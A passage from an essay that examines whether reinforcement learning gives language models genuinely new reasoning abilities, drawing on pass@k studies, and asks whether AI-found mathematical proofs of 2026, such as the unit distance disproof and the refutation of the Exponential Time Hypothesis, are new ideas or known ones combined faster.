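The two curves cross at 13 attempts. With one attempt, the trained model scores four times as high as the base model, but it never solves the harder problems, which the base model usually solves within a hundred attempts. If training had taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not solve at all, without making it worse at others, its curve would have stayed above the base model's.

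### The crossings that Yue and colleagues found

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead of their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models eventually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that combine pictures with mathematics. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable settings of a neural network. The mathematics tests allowed between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

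They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The same model after reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

Longer training widened the gap in one run. The figures below are for competition problems that Yue and colleagues had kept out of the training set:

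| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect new abilities.

Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with Go to the number of options. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves each turn, so AlphaGo Zero could start from random play. Random text almost never solves a maths problem, so a language model must first learn from human text to earn any reward. But its attempts stay close to what it learned from that text, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions it already tends to write.

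Pass@k favours the base model, though, because a perfect checker picks out any correct answer among its attempts. If a base model catches up after 1,000 attempts, it can write the right answer, but the test doesn't show whether it can recognise that answer. By this standard, AlphaGo's imitation network already "had" move 37, but AlphaGo still needed its search and value network to pick the move out.

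### Lucky guesses

Pass@k in mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. A smaller language model judged each solution several times. The 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because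 they appeared after the base model's training data had been collected.

The trained model's advantage was much less clear on easier tests, and it disappeared on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems included no physics. The judge came from a family of models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so it might favour solutions written in that style. Wen and colleagues could check only some of its verdicts by hand.

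Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model was making lucky guesses, and read some of its solutions. Among the hardest AIME problems the base model solved, they could judge six, and five of those had at least one valid solution. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, where the curves also crossed, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base models' late success on the AIME, but not the crossings in general.

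### Longer training and hidden gains

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in May 2025 with ProRL, a method for much longer training. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others.

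In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that longer training lowered a model's score when it had many attempts. They trained the model on the same 7,500 maths problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, and with 256 attempts it fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. ProRL's longer training may have helped because it covered a wider range of tasks. ProRL also repeatedly reset the reference model that limits how far training can drift.

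Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. A model typically makes eight attempts at each problem during training. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably near one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model favour a narrower set of solutions, which can make it miss answers to other problems.

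They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total fell and hid the gains. Part of this change is due to chance, because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average will show no success in 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. This training penalises wrong attempts, which makes answers the model hasn't yet tried more likely. A model trained with a refined version of this method solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (63.3%) within 256 attempts, compared with 16 (53.3%) for the base model and 14 (46.7%) for a model trained in the standard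 way. On the other three tests, the refined version beat the base model by at most 0.4 points, so there is evidence for new abilities, but not much.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, report a similar pattern in a trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success with one attempt kept climbing. They call these phases discovery and sharpening, and suggest that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage. That is plausible, but a score also levels off when a test has few unsolved problems left.

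The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

### Problems the base model never solves

The clearest case of new behaviour comes from puzzles that no language model could have seen. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, such as accepting only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Their four-billion-parameter base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training, it solved all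 of them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed completely, because it compares a model's attempts at a problem with each other and has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This raised the rate of full solutions, but it stayed below 1%. They then rewarded only full solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

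Even this doesn't prove that the base model had no solution. With no success in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,300, which is higher than the probability AlphaGo's imitation network assigned to move 37. But turning an answer that rare into one the model gives every time is at least as large a change as the one that led AlphaGo to play move 37.

The method also needed help from its designers. Even with partial credit, the model stayed at zero on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. Training it on easier puzzles first worked when those puzzles also involved patterns of colours, but failed when they involved numbers, even though they were about as difficult as the easier colour puzzles.

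AlphaGo didn't need this kind of help, because in self-play its opponent was always about as strong as it was. It won roughly half its games at every stage of training, so it always had something to learn from. A language model given a fixed set of problems may find every one too easy or too hard.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to recreate this advantage in *Absolute Zero* (2025), where one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets the most reward for inventing puzzles that it rarely solves, but none for puzzles that it never solves, so the puzzles get harder as the model improves, as in self-play. But unlike a program that gets better at Go by learning to beat itself, a model that learns to solve its own puzzles may not be getting better at the problems people want solved.

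### New combinations of old steps

A model can learn to solve a problem without learning any new step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning produces new abilities mainly in this way.

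It's hard to say whether such a solution is new. The model could already produce each step, but a chess combination also consists of legal moves that any beginner knows. Silver describes self-play similarly in *AI Finds A Way*. The program makes millions of "micro discoveries", each building on the last, until it reaches ideas that people don't know. In a long enough task, making good steps more likely can amount to finding a new strategy.

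Sun and colleagues tested how well skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer to new problems, using the task of writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or a moving one. It then solved 60–70% of the problems of some types that combined two skills, while the base model solved almost none. But it scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

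A model can also learn a qualitatively better method and still switch to a quantitative one when a problem looks unfamiliar. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model short programs and asked which inputs would produce a given output. After training, it scored about 90% on programs similar to those it had practised on, and worked backwards step by step in 85% of cases. On programs that changed the length of the input, its accuracy fell to 6%. It worked backwards less than half the time, and mostly tried one string of digits after another until it ran out of space. Adding training problems with only one correct answer nearly doubled how often it worked backwards on unfamiliar programs.

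Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the networks, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal patterns linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) studied a much smaller model and found no change in how the network represents arithmetic mistakes. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only sharpened what the model already knew. The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, which counts slightly against that conclusion, but the rise amounts to about three problems out of 128, too few to be strong evidence either way.

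### Outplaying every teacher without a new idea

A model can surpass all the people it learned from even without reinforcement learning. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the chess games of online players rated up to 1,000. It played at a level of about 1,500 when it almost always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The researchers called this "transcendence".

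The model averages out the players' errors. Suppose in some position each player plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these percentages will also play the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move will play the best one every time.

This works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, the model will make it every time. In the experiment, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their games were less varied. The method makes a model more reliable than any of the players it learned from, but it doesn't add ideas they lacked. It also can't produce a move like move 37, because a rare move is outvoted by more common ones.

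Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), it helps when a model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the model gives the correct answer only rarely. Unlike a vote, a checker can reward a rare answer, but only if the model produces it during training. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt appears in only about 8% of rounds of eight attempts. In the other rounds, the checker has no correct answer to reward, and training on other problems may make the rare answer even rarer.

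### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data can't take AI much further. They write that developers have already used most of the high-quality text, and that a system that imitates people can't find theorems or technologies that people don't yet have. A system trained on the reasoning of an earlier century would have inherited that century's errors in physics, and a system has to test its ideas in the world to correct such errors.

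Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years, with rewards based on measurable outcomes such as exam results or heart rate. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. So they still see a role for human data, but expect experience to become the larger source of improvement.

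The best case against them is that human knowledge determines what a system can learn from experience. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because even a game between two random players produces a winner. StarCraft is much simpler than most real work, but DeepMind still had to keep AlphaStar close to human play. In the study by Yue and colleagues, imitating a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning narrowed it. On this view, better human or machine teachers would help more than more trial and error.

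That evidence comes mostly from small models that answered a question once and then learned whether they were right. They couldn't learn in the way Silver and Sutton have in mind, by running an experiment, seeing it fail and trying something else. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that such interaction might let models go beyond what their base models can do. A fair test would train an agent this way for a long time, then compare it with its base model, given the same tools, feedback and number of attempts.

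## Are the AI proofs of 2026 new ideas or known ideas combined faster?

In 2026, AI systems solved several hundred open problems in mathematics, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. Mathematical proofs can be checked exactly, as can the result of a Go game. Almost everything people know about mathematics is also written down, so specialists can often trace where the ideas in a proof came from.

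### Three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden distinguished three ways to reach a creative idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploring finds new possibilities within an established style or set of rules, as a composer does by writing another fugue. Transforming changes one of the rules, so that people can think of things the old rules excluded. Geometers did this in the 19th century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

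The scheme is useful for describing proofs, but we can only tell exploration from transformation after deciding what the rules were. Move 37 is exploration if the rules are those of Go, but it might be transformation if they include what teachers told their pupils. The scheme also doesn't measure difficulty, since combining two ideas from distant fields can be harder than dropping a rule. A combination is therefore a quantitative achievement only if more people or more time would have produced it.

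### The unit distance problem

If you draw n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs, because a unit length can then join points several steps apart.

If the grid's spacing is 1/√65, each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance one instead of four, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A spacing of 1/√1105 gives 32. With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs at distance one grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

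On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100, but it eventually outgrows Erdős's factor for any value of c.

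The model started where Erdős did, with a grid of Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and each extra prime of this kind puts more grid points on the same circle. Erdős used more and more of these primes while staying in the same number system.

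The model did the reverse. It fixed a set of primes and used ever larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. Each system forms a lattice in a high-dimensional space, and the model projected part of that lattice onto the plane. This works only if the lattices don't spread out too much as the dimension rises. A 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich guarantees that suitable number systems exist.

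### Where the idea came from

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. The step that finds many points on the circle resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. Hendrik Lenstra had used similar towers of number systems in the 1980s to build error-correcting codes. The new ingredient was letting the number systems grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

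In Boden's terms, the model explored Erdős's construction and combined it with tools from number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The number theorist Arul Shankar credits it with "original ingenious ideas". These judgements are compatible because Bubeck is talking about the tools and Shankar about how the model used them.

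Experts had reasons to avoid this route. Sawin points out that any single larger number system gives exactly Erdős's bound, so there was no obvious reason to expect a sequence of them to do better. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, had briefly looked for a counterexample but made no progress. He thought of letting the systems grow but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

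Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, lists four things a mathematician needed to do:

- spend significant time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, which Erdős and most experts believed
- persist in generalising Erdős's grid to other number systems
- know the relevant number theory well enough to finish

If one in 20 of the people working on the problem met each of the last three conditions, independently, only one in 8,000 would meet all three. That is close to the estimated chance that a human would play move 37, and it means that a large enough group would probably find the idea.

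Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believes that the small group of experts who studied the model's proof could have found a counterexample themselves in about the same time, if somebody had brought them together to look for one. This would make the model's advantage quantitative. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble that group, and deciding to look for a counterexample was part of the achievement. Tsimerman also warns that it's easier to believe a proof was within reach after reading it.

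According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three other mathematicians have since used techniques related to the idea to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### Counting the hints an expert would need

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also wrote about the unit distance proof, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert hints until they can reconstruct the proof. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

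2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k sequences. This also gives a rough border between quantitative and qualitative superhuman ability. With ten bits of hints there are 1,024 sequences, so a thousand research teams could try nearly all of them. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, which is too many for any realistic number of teams to try.

Gowers's first two hints for the unit distance problem are "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". Sawin added a third, to try ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers isn't sure these three would be enough, but he guesses that the full list is fairly short. He thinks an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances, which brought several surprising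 tools into the subject.

The first hint, that the conjecture is false, gives more information to someone who firmly believes it is true. An expert who thought both answers equally likely would gain one bit, while an expert who thought the conjecture had a 1 in 32 chance of being false would gain five. Gowers writes that he had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But he expected that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could claim were easier than they had looked.

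### Ten results in August and 372 in October

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says each one resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on it. One result is a group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that finite rearrangements can't approximate it. Mathematicians had not known whether such a group existed. 机器之心's *OpenAI下一代模型Astra* (2026) reports that the model also found a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and wrote a computer-checkable version of each proof.

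The tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an existing OpenAI model, or $200 per result. This figure covers only the successes. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is true and each failure cost as much as a success, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per result. That would still be cheap for a problem that had been open for at least a decade.

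The largest release came on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

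The share of problems solved has risen over the year:

| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved or advanced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | About 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the teams chose different problems and the October figure includes partial solutions. OpenAI's October rate was about 6% if only full solutions are counted. The problems also became harder, so the rates probably understate how much the models improved.

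### What specialists found in the October proofs

One of the October papers concerns polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always tell whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this result to fractions by finding a particular kind of formula that defines the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof needs no such formula and relies on two other new number theory results from the same release. Avoiding a step that experts considered necessary comes closer to transforming than anything in the unit distance proof.

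In another case, a specialist, Roman Sauer, recognised his own method in the model's solutions. He often replaces a smooth shape with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that the model used this trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", although his own method was central to them.

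If someone who knows a technique that well is stunned by where it works, then knowing the technique isn't enough to find the solution, which also requires recognizing that the technique applies. But Sauer doesn't say whether he had tried to solve either problem, so we can't tell whether he would have recognized this too.

Opinions of the other proofs vary widely. A partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis mainly makes two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found "a completely new bizarre code" in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

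Changing the questions mathematicians ask is an important form of transformation, but none of the results could show it because people had already posed all the problems. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

### How many famous problems fell

A company that chooses what to publish can make its results look more important than they are, so an independent list of problems is a better test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. djbinder credits dozens of recent solutions to AI systems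 or to people with heavy AI assistance.

The ranking measures attention, not depth. Papers may mention a problem often because it is easy to state or because many other theorems depend on it. But someone has probably tried to solve a frequently mentioned problem, whereas a common explanation for the first AI solutions to Erdős's problems was that nobody had tried those problems.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

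So Gowers's reason for relief in May no longer held by the end of the year. The share of counterexamples shows that AI systems aren't succeeding just by stumbling on exceptions to rules that people believed. It doesn't show how original the other results are, since a proof can be a long combination of known steps.

### What wide reading and many attempts explain

Much of the record fits a quantitative explanation. In January, the DeepMind team found forgotten solutions in the literature to nine problems the website listed as open, and solved only four itself. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a chatbot had solved one of Erdős's problems, and learned within hours that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. In these cases, the models' main advantage over their users was that they drew on more of the literature.

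The models also keep going when the work is unpromising. Shankar read the edited record of the unit distance model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, trying ideas from many fields in quick succession. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Bloom describes this as "superhuman levels of patience" combined with familiarity with a vast array of techniques.

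Failures are harder to assess. Wood warns that people see the successful proofs but not the times when AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. Henry Wilton, a specialist in group theory, complained in October that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. OpenAI published the approximate number of problems it tried, but that total doesn't show how many attempts it made at each. The company released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

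A missing citation can also make a borrowed idea look original. The unit distance paper left out earlier work with closely related ideas, and Wood notes that the model was in some sense familiar with all of that work. Researchers could test how much a model depends on a particular paper by training a second model without that paper and giving it the same problem.

### Why more thinking isn't the whole explanation

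The models probably did less thinking on these problems than people had, so they probably didn't win simply by thinking more. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person reading at 250 words per minute would need between 50 and 1,000 hours to read that much text. OpenAI tried about 11 problems for each one it solved or advanced, so if the failures were equally long, the text behind each success would take between 500 and 11,000 hours to read.

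For comparison, 50 specialists who each spend three months on a problem put in about 25,000 hours in total. Famous problems have had far more attention than that. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the unit distance problem. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found almost all the major open problems in his field on the October list.

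Many of these human hours went into similar attempts, though. Most people who worked on the unit distance problem had similar training and tried to prove the conjecture. A thousand people who share a wrong assumption can all fail for the same reason, so their work doesn't count as a thousand independent attempts.

Breadth of knowledge probably accounts for much of the difference. Suppose mathematics has 100 specialities and a typical mathematician knows three of them well. Then 1,650 mathematicians with the right backgrounds could cover all 4,950 possible pairs. But there are about 3.9 million combinations of four specialities, and a mathematician who knows only three can't cover any of them alone. Teams could, but there aren't enough mathematicians to form millions of teams. A model that knows all 100 specialities can try any combination.

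This knowledge, like that in an encyclopedia, is by itself only a quantitative advantage. But having all the facts available together makes it possible to find combinations that no realistic number of people could search for. The greater quantity then produces a qualitative advantage, much as AlphaGo Zero's large number of games produced better judgement.

The model still has to choose among millions of combinations and can't try them all within three hours, so it must have some sense of which ones are promising. This is the best available evidence for better judgement, though indirect. A separate dispute is whether training created that sense or only made the model use it more reliably.

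Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, offered another explanation in May. He thought the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed something accessible, but he guessed that such problems were not rare. If he was right, most of the October results may be proofs that were within experts' reach. Each proof would then be less impressive, but thousands of experts would have repeatedly missed what a model could find in a few hours.

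A fairer comparison would use results that AI companies haven't published yet. Mixed teams of specialists could work on problems the model has already solved, starting with a single hint, such as whether the conjecture is true. If most teams succeeded within a few months, the model's lead would be quantitative. If they needed many more hints, it would be closer to qualitative by Gowers's measure.

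The unit distance result looks mainly quantitative, given Wood's judgement and the short list of hints. The October release is harder to explain that way because it includes many problems on which specialists had already spent more effort than the model did.

### The search for elliptic curves of high rank

AI has had less success with new ideas in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, which seems well suited to it. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers. Some of these curves have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and a standard procedure can generate all of them from a few starting solutions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions it needs. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare.

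In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 19 November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and his colleague Ava Howell had announced curves of rank 30 and 31 in August. People using AI have since found thousands more at those ranks. Samuel Li, an engineer who takes part in the search, estimates that he and others have examined about 10^19 curves. Three of them have rank at least 32.

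All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies invented in 2006, which involves searching slices of a particular surface. For many years his was the only useful surface anyone knew, though Li has found several others since August. The AI-assisted search has therefore gone further with a human idea, and its advantage is quantitative.

Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering this would take a new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. No such records came, and Combes sees no sign that any person or machine has found such a method.

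This is a limitation, but it doesn't show that people are better at finding new ideas, since they haven't found one here either. There may also be an upper limit on ranks, in which case no method could keep producing new records.

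## Are machine proofs beyond human understanding or only not yet understood?

A computer can confirm that a theorem is true even if nobody knows why. The day after OpenAI released its October proofs, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Perhaps people hadn't read them yet. A proof may also be too long for anyone to read, or contain ideas that no person could grasp, however well explained. Only a proof with such ideas would be beyond human understanding.

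### What would count as evidence

A long proof is poor evidence that a theorem is hard to understand. For example, if two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can't cover the 62 squares that are left. A computer can prove this by trying every arrangement and printing an enormous list of failures. A much shorter proof uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes could only cover 31 of each.

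Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, because no formula can take the length of a statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could tell whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements. Yet such a long proof might contain no difficult idea, just as a chess tablebase contains none.

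Evidence that an idea is beyond human grasp would therefore need two parts. Experts would have to study the proof for years, with the best available explanations, and still be unable to use its idea on a related problem. Another AI system would have to solve problems of that type that it couldn't solve before reading the proof. Without the second part, the experts might have failed because the proof contains no reusable idea. Schut and colleagues used a similar filter in chess when they kept only the concepts that helped a weaker program. Nobody has run such a test on the proofs of 2026, which are too recent for experts to have studied them for years.

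### Human proofs can be opaque too

People have also published proofs that other experts could check but not explain. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls his first term as a graduate student in 1985. His advisor, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten draft of the switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step. When he presented the proof, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

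Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result on how little of a proof one needs to read to check it. Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof more than a decade after the first. Fortnow might have concluded that the theorem was beyond him if he had judged it by its original proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists took only days to simplify one of the most important AI results of 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each extra switch doubles that number.

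In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of its algorithm as roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 for 2^64 switches, 0.5 for 2^256 and 0.19 for 2^4096. It eventually falls below any fixed value, so no c can work.

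OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside effort to understand the proof before its release, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and that the team prepared a clearer one for publication. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They could simplify it because they didn't try to match OpenAI's running time, and any algorithm that beats 2^(cn) for every c is enough to refute the hypothesis.

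A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that uses only elementary methods. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement on AI use. In it, Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas behind their constructions, but say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and to explore and formalise possible proofs. People could therefore learn from the original idea, though we can't tell how long Mazor and Pass would have needed without the model.

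Anthropic had also refuted the hypothesis. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is on a preprint server that labels how well people understand each submission, and this one is labeled "some parts". Within days, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) used the same method to refute a related hypothesis. It also estimates that algorithms of this type can't beat older ones on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 switches. Anthropic's algorithm is therefore useless in practice, but that doesn't make it harder to understand.

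### The strange code in the Unique Games proof

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from OpenAI's October release, looked much stranger to experts. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as, roughly, the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough.

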